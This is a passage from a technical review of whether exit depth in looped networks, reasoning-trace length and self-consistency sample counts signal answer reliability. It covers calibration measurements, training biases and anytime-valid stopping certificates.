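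To separate the two effects, Popescu and colleagues trained other networks in which each loop had a fixed weight, the same for every input. One set of weights was 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17 for loops one to six. These networks had no gate, so they stopped based on a simple confidence measure, such as the gap between the scores of the top two answers. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the number of operations gives an exact measure of difficulty.

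With these fixed weights and the score-gap rule, the networks reached 99 percent accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. Under the same preset distribution, networks with a linear gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95 percent, and networks whose gate was a small neural network needed 3.6. No gated network reached 98 percent. The gates still sent harder expressions to later loops, so exit depth tracked difficulty even in networks that performed poorly.

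A further test traced the problem to the network that training with a gate produces. Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new gates, which could no longer affect the computation. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the old gate on a network trained with one. In a pair of networks that the researchers timed, the one trained with a gate got 75.4 percent right when it stopped early and 76.1 percent when it ran all six loops, so early stopping caused very few of its errors. The other got 100 percent right with an average of 1.26 loops.

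The pattern was weaker in Ouro, the family of large looped models from which two of the LEV models were built. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's own gate with simple rules on two model sizes and six benchmarks. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, and most of the differences in accuracy were small. In one comparison, using the same network and questions, the gate got 72.8 percent right with 3.94 loops on average, while a rule that exited once the network's internal state stopped changing got 72.9 percent right with 3.13. They report only average accuracy and average depth, so a(t) can't be calculated for any of these rules. The results do show that a curve measured under one rule or one round of training may not apply after either has changed.

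### Miscalibration at individual exits

Measurements on image classifiers suggest that confidence is not equally trustworthy at every exit, and that an operator therefore can't compare answers from different exits by confidence alone. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, trained an MSDNet with eight exits on a standard set of images in 100 categories. Its calibration error grew with depth. At the sixth exit, it got 74.2 percent of all images right with a calibration error of 0.10. The deeper exits were also more overconfident, much as Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network was more overconfident than their five-layer one.

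Calibration error alone doesn't reveal the direction of the mismatch. *ADC-RANet* (2026) therefore reports a signed bias for each exit k,

SBₖ = average confidence at exit k − accuracy at exit k,

which is positive when the exit is overconfident. RANet, a classifier that starts with a low-resolution version of the image, was overconfident across its exits. The paper's remedy is to train on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, so that a picture made of 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog has a target of 0.7 and 0.3. This discourages extreme probabilities and adds no computation when the network is in use.

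A more common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides an exit's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Kubaty and colleagues tried it on three image classifiers, and it reduced the average calibration error across exits from between 0.16 and 0.21 to 0.02 in all three. The classifiers' accuracy at half the full computation rose by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and at a quarter of the computation two of the three did slightly worse. Temperature scaling doesn't make any exit a better classifier, because the answer each exit ranks first stays the same. It affects only which inputs pass the threshold at each exit, and so how deep they go before exiting. Kubaty and colleagues also made one network overconfident on purpose and found that it balanced accuracy against computation better than the calibrated version.

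Mofakhami and colleagues use a lookup instead. For example, when an exit gives a confidence of 0.8, the network looks up how often that exit was right on past images with similar confidence, and stops if the share is high enough. The lookup uses both depth and confidence, so it can correct for an exit that is more overconfident than the others. But if it includes past images that an earlier exit would have answered, it will still overstate the accuracy of late exits because of the selection effect described earlier.

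A lookup also goes out of date when the inputs change. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) trains a second function to estimate how far each exit's probabilities can be trusted, and multiplies the confidence by this estimate. If the network is 0.9 confident and the estimate is 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the input will usually go on to the next layer. The system also keeps adjusting the threshold as inputs arrive, based on the product and the number of layers needed. It ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full network and lost less than 2 percent in performance. The adjustment uses no labels, so the system can't directly detect when its estimate of trustworthiness is wrong on new inputs.

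### Answers that get worse with more computation

More computation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and that wrong answer comes out late. On LevBench, the second loop of the 2.6-billion LEV model corrected its answers to 20.4 percent of the questions and made right answers wrong on 8.6 percent. When the second loop changed whether an answer was right, the change was an improvement about 70 percent of the time. On 12.6 percent of the questions, the model was right at some earlier loop and wrong at the last. Song and colleagues calculated that, on their development questions, a rule that knew the right answers and stopped at the first loop to produce one would raise accuracy to 85.9 percent, from 77.4 percent when always running four loops, with about a third of the computation.

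Going back to an earlier answer is still more likely to hurt than help. *LoopCD* (2026) looked at a looped language model's word choices that had not been settled throughout the second half of the loops. Replacing such a choice with the main alternative from those loops turned wrong results into right ones in 9.9 percent of cases and right into wrong in 23.9 percent. A late change of answer may justify asking a reviewer, but not automatically restoring the earlier answer.

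Confidence can also keep growing after the answers have stopped improving much. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model to choose among options over eight loops. Accuracy rose from 58.4 percent after one loop to 70.4 percent after three, and then only to 72.0 percent after eight. Calibration error fell to 0.082 by the third loop, then rose slightly to 0.093 by the eighth. The later loops did make the model's confidence a slightly better guide to whether a question lacked the key evidence. The chance that the model was more confident on a question with that evidence than on one without it rose from 0.921 to 0.935.

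*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on predicting the next word fragment in mathematics problems. With further looping, its accuracy dropped from 0.605 to 0.580, and its calibration error rose from a low of 0.057 to 0.087 at the end. In two other looped models, calibration barely changed from loop to loop. Whether the last loop is best thus depends on the model and the task, even within one family of networks.

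### Confident errors at the first exit

The worst errors for deferral are those that a network makes early and with high confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which their classifier mislabeled an easy-looking photograph of a snake. It stopped at its fifth layer because its confidence had passed 0.75, so a rule based on exit depth or confidence would not have sent the image to a reviewer.

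In the LEV figures, answers to questions from new sources that stopped after one loop had a stated confidence of 93.3 percent, which implies about 7 errors per 100 answers. The actual number was about 21. Reviewing only late exits would miss all of these errors, and so would reviewing only answers with confidence below 0.81, because they had all passed that threshold. An operator can detect the problem only by also checking some early, confident answers, especially when questions start coming from a new source.

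Depth might still help to sort answers with the same confidence by reliability. It would add nothing if each exit's probability fully reflected the earlier outputs, as in the martingale condition. The MSDNet measurements suggest that it can help in practice, because an answer with a confidence of 0.9 is likely to be correct less often at a deep, more overconfident exit than at a shallow one. In the LEV models, which had a separate temperature for each loop, calibration error on the hard questions showed no trend with depth, so depth may add less there.

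Kubaty and colleagues provide an indirect test. They gave their stopping add-on the probabilities from all exits so far instead of only the current one. Accuracy fell by 0.15 points at a quarter of the full computation, but rose by 0.6 points at half and 0.8 points at three-quarters. The earlier outputs therefore contained a little extra information. The test is indirect because the add-on predicted when to stop, not whether the answer was right.

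None of these experiments directly measures how much adding depth to confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator with labeled cases can measure this by comparing accuracy across exits for answers with nearly equal confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.95. Some of the last exit's difference in accuracy will already show in its confidence scores, because that exit also answers every case that never reached the threshold.

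## Does a longer reasoning trace mean a less reliable answer?

A longer reasoning trace usually means a less reliable answer. Language models tend to write more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. How well length separates the two varies, from an AUROC of 0.52 on some multiple-choice questions to 0.97 on some open-ended mathematics. Much of the relation arises because hard problems take more text and also cause more errors, so the extra text itself need not make an answer worse.

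### How a model ends its reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software samples each token from the probabilities the model assigns to its whole vocabulary. In a reasoning model, one of these tokens marks the end of the reasoning and the start of the final answer. If this token had a probability of 0.001 at every step, traces would average 1,000 tokens, and at 0.0002 they would average 5,000. In practice, the probability changes from step to step, depending on the text so far.

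Trace length is a stopping time because the model's probability of stopping at each token depends only on what it has already written. The model learns this probability in training, much as PonderNet learns its halting probability. Unlike Wald's test, a reasoning model has no set threshold and can stop at any odds, so its curve a(t) can have any shape, and we have to measure it. The only explicit stopping rule is usually a token cap, which corresponds to t_max.

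### Trace length and stated confidence

Devic and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all descended from the Qwen2.5 family of open models. This let them compare the signal before and after reasoning training. They used ten sets of questions, including medical exams, trivia and general knowledge, and asked each model to express its confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and through a list of its five best guesses.

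Trace length was a poor confidence signal in the models without reasoning training. After the training, the average AUROC for trace length came within 0.02 to 0.03 of the average for stated confidence in every model. In OpenThinker2-32B, trace length averaged 0.73, about midway between the two invented news classifiers, A (0.58) and B (0.86). Its scores ranged from 0.62 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia. Length worked about as well when the prompt did not mention confidence.

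The two signals overlap only partly. Among answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were less often right, so it helps to combine them. Devic and colleagues rescaled each signal to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then added them up, with a long trace counting against the answer:

score = (confidence − mean confidence) / s_c − (length − mean length) / s_l,

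where s_c and s_l are the standard deviations. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence, one standard deviation above its average, after a trace two standard deviations longer than average. The score is 1 − 2 = −1, so an operator would rank this answer below average despite its high stated confidence. The calculation requires a batch of answers but no answer key. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the combined score was the best of the three methods in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

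Devic and colleagues later presented these results at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The main reservation is that every model came from the same family. Accuracy ranged from 37 to 90 percent, and both trace length and stated confidence became weaker signals on subsets of questions where the models did badly. Both signals may therefore be less useful for a system that fails most of its cases.

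### Training that makes wrong answers longer

Some of the relation could be an accident of how developers train these models. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of n answers to a training problem, and each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

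If this *advantage* is positive, training makes the answer's tokens more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, write out the full loss. Apart from two safeguards that keep the updates small, training maximizes

(1/n) Σⱼ (1/tⱼ) Σₖ Aⱼ · ρⱼₖ,

where tⱼ is the number of tokens in answer j, and ρⱼₖ is the new probability of its k-th token divided by the old one.

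The bias comes from the factor 1/tⱼ, which divides each answer's advantage by its length. Suppose a group contains two right and two wrong answers, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The last column leaves out the factor 1/n, which is the same for all four answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 |
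| Right, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one. When both answers are right, it reinforces each token of the short one four times as strongly. Over many updates, this could leave the model with short right answers and long wrong ones, even if the extra text had nothing to do with difficulty.

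Devic and colleagues credit this analysis to Liu and colleagues, who proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division by length. Devic's team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both methods on mathematics problems. The average AUROC of trace length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The increase therefore doesn't depend on the bias, although the signal was weak in all three versions. The gap in length between right and wrong answers was wider in Skywork-OR1, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers also left out the division. However, Skywork-OR1 started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so some of the pattern may come from that earlier training.

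Developers can also change trace lengths on purpose. Yi and colleagues reward a model for right answers and subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from a target length. The target is the length of the shortest right answer in a group of attempts at the same problem, or the group's average length if every answer is wrong. This shortened traces by 50 to 80 percent while roughly preserving accuracy. On problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, their 7-billion-parameter model's average trace fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288, and its accuracy rose from 36.7 to 53.3 percent. A 6,000-token trace was about half the average length before training but longer than average afterward. An operator who kept using the old curve a(t) after such an update would misjudge many answers.

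### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that length is informative because of reasoning training. The paper is mainly about whether repeated answers agree, but it also tests length as a signal in eight open models. Two Qwen3 models account for four of the eight, because each is counted once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, using the same weights. Two others, from Google's Gemma-3 family, had no reasoning training.

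On MATH-500, a set of 500 open-ended math problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The larger Gemma model had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

Althoubi's explanation is the format of the answers. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 across the open-ended mathematics sets and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice range includes nearly all of Devic and colleagues' results. Their ten sets are mostly knowledge questions, and according to Althoubi, answer lengths vary little on such questions. Length can't rank answers well if they are all about equally long. Reasoning training may then help by making lengths vary more, while on hard mathematics problems even models without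 that training write long answers.

Multiple choice also weakens the signal through lucky guesses. Suppose a model has the answer to a fraction K of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance c of guessing right,

K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Nothing in the model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so no signal computed from that output can have an AUROC above

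K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a.

The smaller Gemma model got 38.6 percent right on a set of four-option science questions. This gives K = 0.181, so about half of its right answers were guesses, and the limit is 0.735. A signal that looks mediocre on these questions may be close to the best possible.

Format is only part of the explanation. Two of Devic and colleagues' ten sets have free answers. For OpenThinker2-32B, one of these had the highest AUROC of all the sets, but the other had a lower AUROC than a multiple-choice set of medical questions. How much the difficulty varies within a set probably also matters, as it did for the mixed coins.

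Althoubi also reports that the AUROC of length was lower on four other benchmarks, by 0.079 to 0.220 depending on the model. In most models, no other signal Althoubi compared fell as much. Some of this drop must again come from the format, because about three-quarters of the problems on the four new benchmarks are multiple choice. The AUROC also pools all four benchmarks, even though trace length and accuracy differ between them. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME problems and got 72 percent right, while on the science questions it averaged about 9,500 tokens and got 63 percent right. An operator who handles both kinds of question and sends the longest traces to a reviewer will send too many of the mathematics answers, which are the more reliable ones.

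### Answers that reach the token limit

A cap on tokens can make length look more informative than it is. If the cap ends a trace before the model has answered, the researchers usually count the case as an error, and it also has the greatest possible length. Suppose a model finishes 900 of 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 200 wrong, and length ranks these with an AUROC of 0.60. The other 100 reach the cap without an answer. They are all wrong and all longer than any right answer, so the AUROC for the whole set is

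(200 × 0.60 + 100 × 1.00) / 300 = 0.73.

Most of the apparent improvement is useless to the operator, who can see that an answer is missing without measuring the trace.

Althoubi capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens. Models reached the cap in fewer than 1 percent of attempts on MATH-500 but in up to 11.4 percent on the AIME. Olmo-3-Think-7B, which had the highest AIME rate, gave no answer in 9.0 percent of its attempts there, nearly a third of all its AIME errors. The high values on MATH-500 are therefore mostly genuine, while the AIME values deserve more caution. The MATH-500 result is especially sound for the larger Gemma model, which reached the cap in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

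Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, left out unfinished answers. They tested three reasoning models on two multiple-choice sets, a set of olympiad mathematics problems and a trivia set. Trace length still predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.686. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the set. So the token limit inflates the relation between length and error in some experiments but does not create it.

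### Hard problems and failed attempts

These figures could arise because harder problems take longer and cause more errors, or because failed attempts at the same problem are longer or shorter than successful ones. For the mixed coins, differences in difficulty explained the whole relation between time and accuracy.

An operator screening a stream of different questions benefits from both relations together. The second relation matters when the difficulty is already known, or when the operator must choose among several answers to the same question.

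There is good evidence that hard problems take models longer. De Varda and colleagues found, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, that the number of tokens a model uses on a problem predicts how long people take to solve it. This held within each kind of task, and the kinds of task that took people longer also took the model more tokens.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reviews several replies to the finding. Dujmović objected that a correlation in behavior doesn't establish a similar mechanism. Vankov and colleagues found that raising models' reasoning effort hardly changed their accuracy in five of six tasks. Hu suggested that the text may be a kind of scaffolding, not directly connected to the effort a problem requires. De Varda and colleagues answered that the pattern across problems is real and needs explaining, but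 left its cause open. An operator can use the pattern without settling this dispute, though Vankov and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a long trace has improved accuracy.

Devic and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty. They gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics questions that another model, GPT-4o, had rated for difficulty. Among questions with the same rating, trace length still distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance. But questions with the same rating can differ considerably in how hard they are for a particular model, so this does not isolate the relation between trace length and correctness within a single problem.

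Wang comes closer by comparing attempts at the same problem. The data, most of which de Varda and colleagues had released, cover people and six reasoning models on three tasks: visual puzzles in which the solver fills in a colored grid (H-ARC), short stories that require physical or social intuition (INTUIT), and judgments about relations between items (Cortes). The table converts Wang's estimates into the difference in typical duration between successful and failed attempts at the same problem, measured in seconds for people and tokens for models.

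| Task | People: successful attempts were | Models: successful attempts were |
|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the visual puzzles, people who succeeded spent more time than people who failed at the same puzzle, while models' successful attempts had shorter traces than their failed ones. Some people who failed seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the median person made only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The difference for people on INTUIT could be due to chance.

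Cortes is the exception, because the models' successful attempts, like people's, were longer than their failed ones. But when Wang fitted people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed attempts were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither estimate is firm. Parts of the H-ARC data are also sparse, since one model made only four errors and another gave a readable answer to only 119 of 400 puzzles.

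A more basic limitation is that each model answered each problem once, so the comparison is between one model's failure and another model's success on the same puzzle. An operator can't use it to decide whether to prefer the shorter of two answers from the same model. To test what the extra text contributes, Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times, with a randomly chosen token budget for each run, and measuring how accuracy changes with the budget.

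In the H-ARC data, people solve easy puzzles faster and more often, but on any one puzzle their successful attempts take longer than their failed ones. These two effects nearly cancel, so the time a person spends on a puzzle barely predicts whether the answer is right. For models, wrong answers tend to have longer traces both across puzzles and within a single puzzle, and the effect across puzzles is larger. A typical trace on a puzzle that every model solved was about 30 percent as long as one on a puzzle that none solved, according to Wang's estimates, whereas successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle differed in length by only about a fifth. Trace length therefore works as a confidence signal here mainly because it measures difficulty.

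### Adding text without information

If length mostly reflects difficulty, making a trace longer should not make its answer less reliable. Braun and colleagues tested an extreme case with Google's Gemma 4 model and 24 easy factual questions, such as what color snow is. They first had the model answer with an empty reasoning section. Then they filled that section with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), up to 20,000 tokens. At each length they checked the model's most likely answer, and it was still the original one, so its correctness did not change.

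An operator who judges Gemma's answers by trace length would rate those with padded traces as very unreliable, much as participants in Kiani and colleagues' experiment became less certain after an artificial delay.

The experiment also tests other confidence measures, some of which depend heavily on length. Measures that add up uncertainty over all tokens rose as the counting went on, because each number added a little more uncertainty. Measures that average uncertainty over tokens fell, because counting is highly predictable. A measure that Braun and colleagues read from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning changed only modestly. This padding is artificial, and a model that digresses on a hard problem might well abandon a correct answer. But a verbose style or repeated checking of a finished answer can also lengthen a trace without changing the result much.

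Braun and colleagues also compared answers of similar length. They sorted each model's answers on each benchmark into ten groups by token count and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, which was nearly inevitable because length varies little within a group. The AUROC of a method that runs the model five times with slightly altered weights fell by 0.094, so length accounted for much of its apparent predictive power. The AUROC of the average entropy of the model's token probabilities fell by only 0.015, from 0.673. An operator who already records trace length would therefore gain more by adding average entropy than by adding the five-run method, although average entropy requires access to the token probabilities.

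### Signs of hesitation within the trace

The content of a long trace may be more informative than its length. Devic and colleagues looked at *forking tokens*, the points where a model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations. Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are often forking tokens. In the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens correlated closely with trace length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly better than the 0.728 for length. Counting a single word gave 0.724, but the researchers chose the best word for each question set after seeing which answers were right.

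Devic and colleagues conclude that forking tokens are a large part of why trace length works as a confidence signal. Althoubi concludes the opposite, that counts of hesitant words work because they measure length. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, such a count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The correlation between length and hesitant words can't alone show which drives the other, since a model that keeps reconsidering will produce more of both. An operator who already measures length should expect a simple count of these words to add little on mathematics problems.

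Hesitation does seem to add information beyond trace length in other tasks. On the visual puzzles, Wang found that failed traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than successful ones, after controlling for length, puzzle and model. On Cortes, failed traces differed by being more repetitive. *SELFDOUBT*, which describes trace length as inconsistent across models, reports that answers whose traces contained no hedging words were right 96 percent of the time, across seven models and three benchmarks. Traces without hedging words are probably also short, so length may again explain some of this accuracy. The finding helps identify answers that a reviewer can skip, but the presence of a hedging word is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

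The timing of the uncertainty matters too. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in six ways. They summarized each measure with five numbers: its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line through the values, and how well that line fits. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer was right. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as the reasoning went on.

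On grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC of this classifier ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models. On a set of logic puzzles it varied much more, from 0.799 for one model to 0.519 for another, which is close to guessing. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main token limit was 2,048, so the results may not carry over to systems that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. The method also requires past cases with known answers and access to the model's internals.

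This signal's advantage is that it is available before the model stops. With only the first 300 tokens of each trace, the AUROC on the mathematics problems still reached 0.801, so much of the warning was present early in these models' traces. If larger models behave the same way, an operator could pass a doubtful case to a reviewer, or restart it, before the model generates the rest of a long trace.

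## Does needing more samples to reach agreement mean a less reliable answer?

Usually it does, because a stopping rule needs more samples when a model's answers to a question are split, and models tend to get such questions wrong more often. But quick agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Even the most rigorous stopping rules establish only that an answer is the model's most common one.

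### Voting and early stopping

Self-consistency samples many answers separately, say 40, and returns the most common one. The most common answer is more accurate than a single sample if the wrong answers differ from one another while the right ones agree.

On easy questions, most of the 40 runs add nothing. Adaptive-Consistency, which Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore checks the tally after every answer. With s₁ votes for the leader and s₂ for the runner-up, it stops when

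∫½¹ q^s₁ (1 − q)^s₂ dq / ∫₀¹ q^s₁ (1 − q)^s₂ dq ≥ γ.

The left side is the probability that the leader really is more common than the runner-up, if every split between the two was equally plausible beforehand. With γ = 0.95, the rule stops after 4 samples if all the answers are identical, after 7 with one dissenting answer (6 to 1), and after 10 with two (8 to 2). So if only two different answers come up, sample count and agreement give the same information. *Strategic Self-Consistency* warns customers that a provider that charges per sample has a financial reason to report more samples than the rule required.

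The threshold γ is not an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a model gives one answer 52 percent of the time and another 48 percent. The probability that the first four samples all give the less common answer is 0.48⁴, or 5.3 percent. That is already more than 5 percent, and the rule can also stop on the wrong answer later.

### Evidence as a series of bets

If the provider runs each sample from scratch, the samples are independent given the prompt, like the coin tosses in Wald's test. But Wald's test also requires us to specify the coin's two possible biases, and nobody knows in advance how often a model gives each answer. An *e-process* avoids this requirement by measuring evidence as winnings from a series of bets.

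Suppose an operator wants to show that a target answer r is more common than a rival answer a. The operator starts with 1 unit of play money and bets a fraction λ of it on each new sample. The money grows by the factor 1 + λ if the sample is r, shrinks by the factor 1 − λ if it is a, and stays the same if it is anything else. The expected factor is

1 + λ(p_r − p_a),

where p_r and p_a are the probabilities of the two answers. If r is no more common than a, this is at most 1, so the operator can't expect to make money. A sequence whose expected next value is at most its present value is called a *supermartingale*. Ville's inequality covers supermartingales too, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. An operator who turns 1 unit into 20 has therefore either had luck that occurs at most 5 percent of the time, or is right that r is more common.

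More generally, an e-process is a running total that is never negative and, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when sampling stops. The operator can check it after every sample and stop at any point without weakening the guarantee.

### A certified stopping rule, step by step

*CITE* turns these bets into a stopping rule. The operator has to fix the target answer before the counted samples begin, for example by taking the leading answer from a separate trial batch, as Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) do in their experiments in *Realized versus Population Reliability*. The operator also chooses an error level ε, here 0.05. The rule allows a probability of ε/3 for each of the three ways it could go wrong, so the money has to reach 3/ε = 60.

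The first condition compares the target with the runner-up. With N_r samples of the target and N_a of the runner-up, the money is

(1 + λ)^N_r × (1 − λ)^N_a.

Suppose the target is "18", λ is 0.5, and the first 16 samples have produced thirteen 18s, two 20s (both among the first ten samples) and one 24. The money is then 1.5¹³ × 0.5² = 48.7. The 17th sample is another 18, which raises the money to 73, so the first condition holds.

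The second condition guards against missing a common answer that has not come up yet. It needs a lower limit L on the target's probability and an upper limit U on the probability of any unseen answer. To find L, the rule tests each value q with another series of bets. The money grows by the factor 1 + λ(1 − q) when the target comes up and shrinks by the factor 1 − λq when it doesn't. If the target's true probability is q or less, the money is unlikely ever to reach 60, so the rule excludes q if the money reaches that amount. L is the highest value excluded. With λ = 1 for these bets, L is about 0.47 after the 17 samples.

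For U, the rule uses the fact that an answer with probability u stays unseen through t samples with probability (1 − u)^t. U is the smallest u for which

(1 − u)^t / u ≤ ε/3.

Dividing by u accounts for how many different answers could be this common, which is at most 1/u. After 17 samples, U is about 0.27. Since L is greater than U, no unseen answer is likely to be more common than the answer 18, so the rule stops and accepts 18. If every sample had been 18, there would have been no second answer to compare it with, and nine samples would have been enough with the same bets.

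No single bet size suits every question. Suppose the target has probability 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3. A bettor who always stakes half the money tends to lose it slowly, even though the target is ahead. If the bettor stakes a quarter instead (λ = 0.25), the money grows by about 2.6 percent per sample and reaches 60 after roughly 160 samples. The rule therefore averages the winnings from several bet sizes, and the average is still a supermartingale.

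If some other answer is at least as common as the target, the chance that the rule ever accepts the target is at most ε. This guarantee holds however many samples the rule takes, and it does not require a list of possible answers. Suppose an operator sets ε to 0.05 and runs the rule on 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them the target is not the model's most common answer. On average, the rule will wrongly accept the target on at most 5 of those 100. The guarantee applies only to whether the target is the model's most common answer, not to whether it is correct.

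### Error rates and savings

*CITE* tests the rule on two language models and three sets of questions. To provoke errors, it sets the target to the second most common answer instead of the most common one. The false acceptance rate reached 5.2 percent for one model on emergency-room cases, within sampling error of the 5 percent limit, and was at most 1.2 percent for every other combination of model and question set. With the most common answer as the target, the rule accepted answers from the other model, Qwen3-30B, on at least 98 percent of the emergency-room questions, after about 12 samples on average.

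An earlier method, Paula Cordero-Encinar and Andrew Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (2025), tests a stronger condition, roughly that the leading answer is more likely than all the others combined. It works poorly when a model gives many different answers. In one simulation designed to resemble such a model, the newer rule certified 93 percent of runs within 512 samples, while the earlier method certified at most 0.2 percent even with 2,048.

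Stopping rules without a certificate can save a lot of computation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a rule that stops at consensus, using questions that models had answered 50 times each. The rule needed 19.8 samples on average. Its error rate was 60.3 percent, the same as with all 50 samples, so stopping early did not reduce the vote's errors.

The number of samples also depends on what information the stopping rule uses. When a model finishes its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, such as 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule that uses these probabilities instead of the single option picked. On a broad exam-style benchmark, it needed 46 to 96 percent fewer samples than rules that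 use only the answers. An operator therefore can't carry over a cut-off such as "review anything that took more than 20 samples" from one stopping rule to another.

Early agreement is less trustworthy when the answers come from unfinished reasoning. In *MARS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted hundreds of parallel reasoning traces at regular intervals to ask for their current answers. On one competition problem, 89 percent of the traces initially gave the same wrong answer, and the correct one overtook it only later. A rule that stopped once the leading answer had been stable for a while cut accuracy on that contest's problems from 70 to 35 percent. Their own rule estimates how likely each trace is to change its answer, and stops when the expected changes could no longer overturn the lead. It used 25 to 47 percent fewer tokens than the full vote, and its accuracy was at most 0.6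 percentage points lower and sometimes slightly higher. Its formal guarantee is only that the answer matches the full vote, not that it is correct.

### Samples that share a source of luck

Some systems save computation by generating the first part of the reasoning once and then branching into many continuations, so the samples are no longer independent. If the shared opening contains a mistake, all the continuations may repeat it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that a betting certificate is still valid in this case, but only for the opening that the system drew. Another opening might lead to a different most common answer.

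The same problem arises when an operator uses many samples of one question to judge how a model behaves on that type of question. If ρ is the correlation between samples of the same question, n of them are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems, the estimated ρ was 0.48, so 20 samples of one problem are worth about two. On average, the answer leading in the trial batch had a probability of only about 42 percent in the later samples. Yet on 24 percent of the problems, the certificate found that the leading answer had a majority. Those certificates may well be right about their own problems, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME problems.

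### The most common answer and the correct one

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90 percent of the time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception. A trial batch will almost certainly make that answer the target. With the bet sizes from the worked example, the rule then accepts it after nine samples in 39 percent of runs, and within 13 samples in about 64 percent. The certificate is valid because the wrong answer is the model's most common one. On the question with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the leading answer might be correct, but the rule would need about 160 samples to accept it. An operator who reviewed the answers with the highest sample counts would then check the correct answer and accept the wrong one without review.

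The sample count mainly measures how far the most common answer is ahead of the runner-up. *CITE* derives a limit on the average number of samples that grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is this lead, so halving the lead can quadruple the count. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the leading answer is correct.

More sampling can't correct this kind of error and may make it worse. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that voting gets steadily more accurate with more samples only when the correct answer is the model's single most common answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and one wrong answer 60 percent. A majority vote of 101 samples is then right only 2 percent of the time. The samples are independent given the prompt, but they are not independent evidence about the truth, just as the five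 network exits that repeated one another were not.

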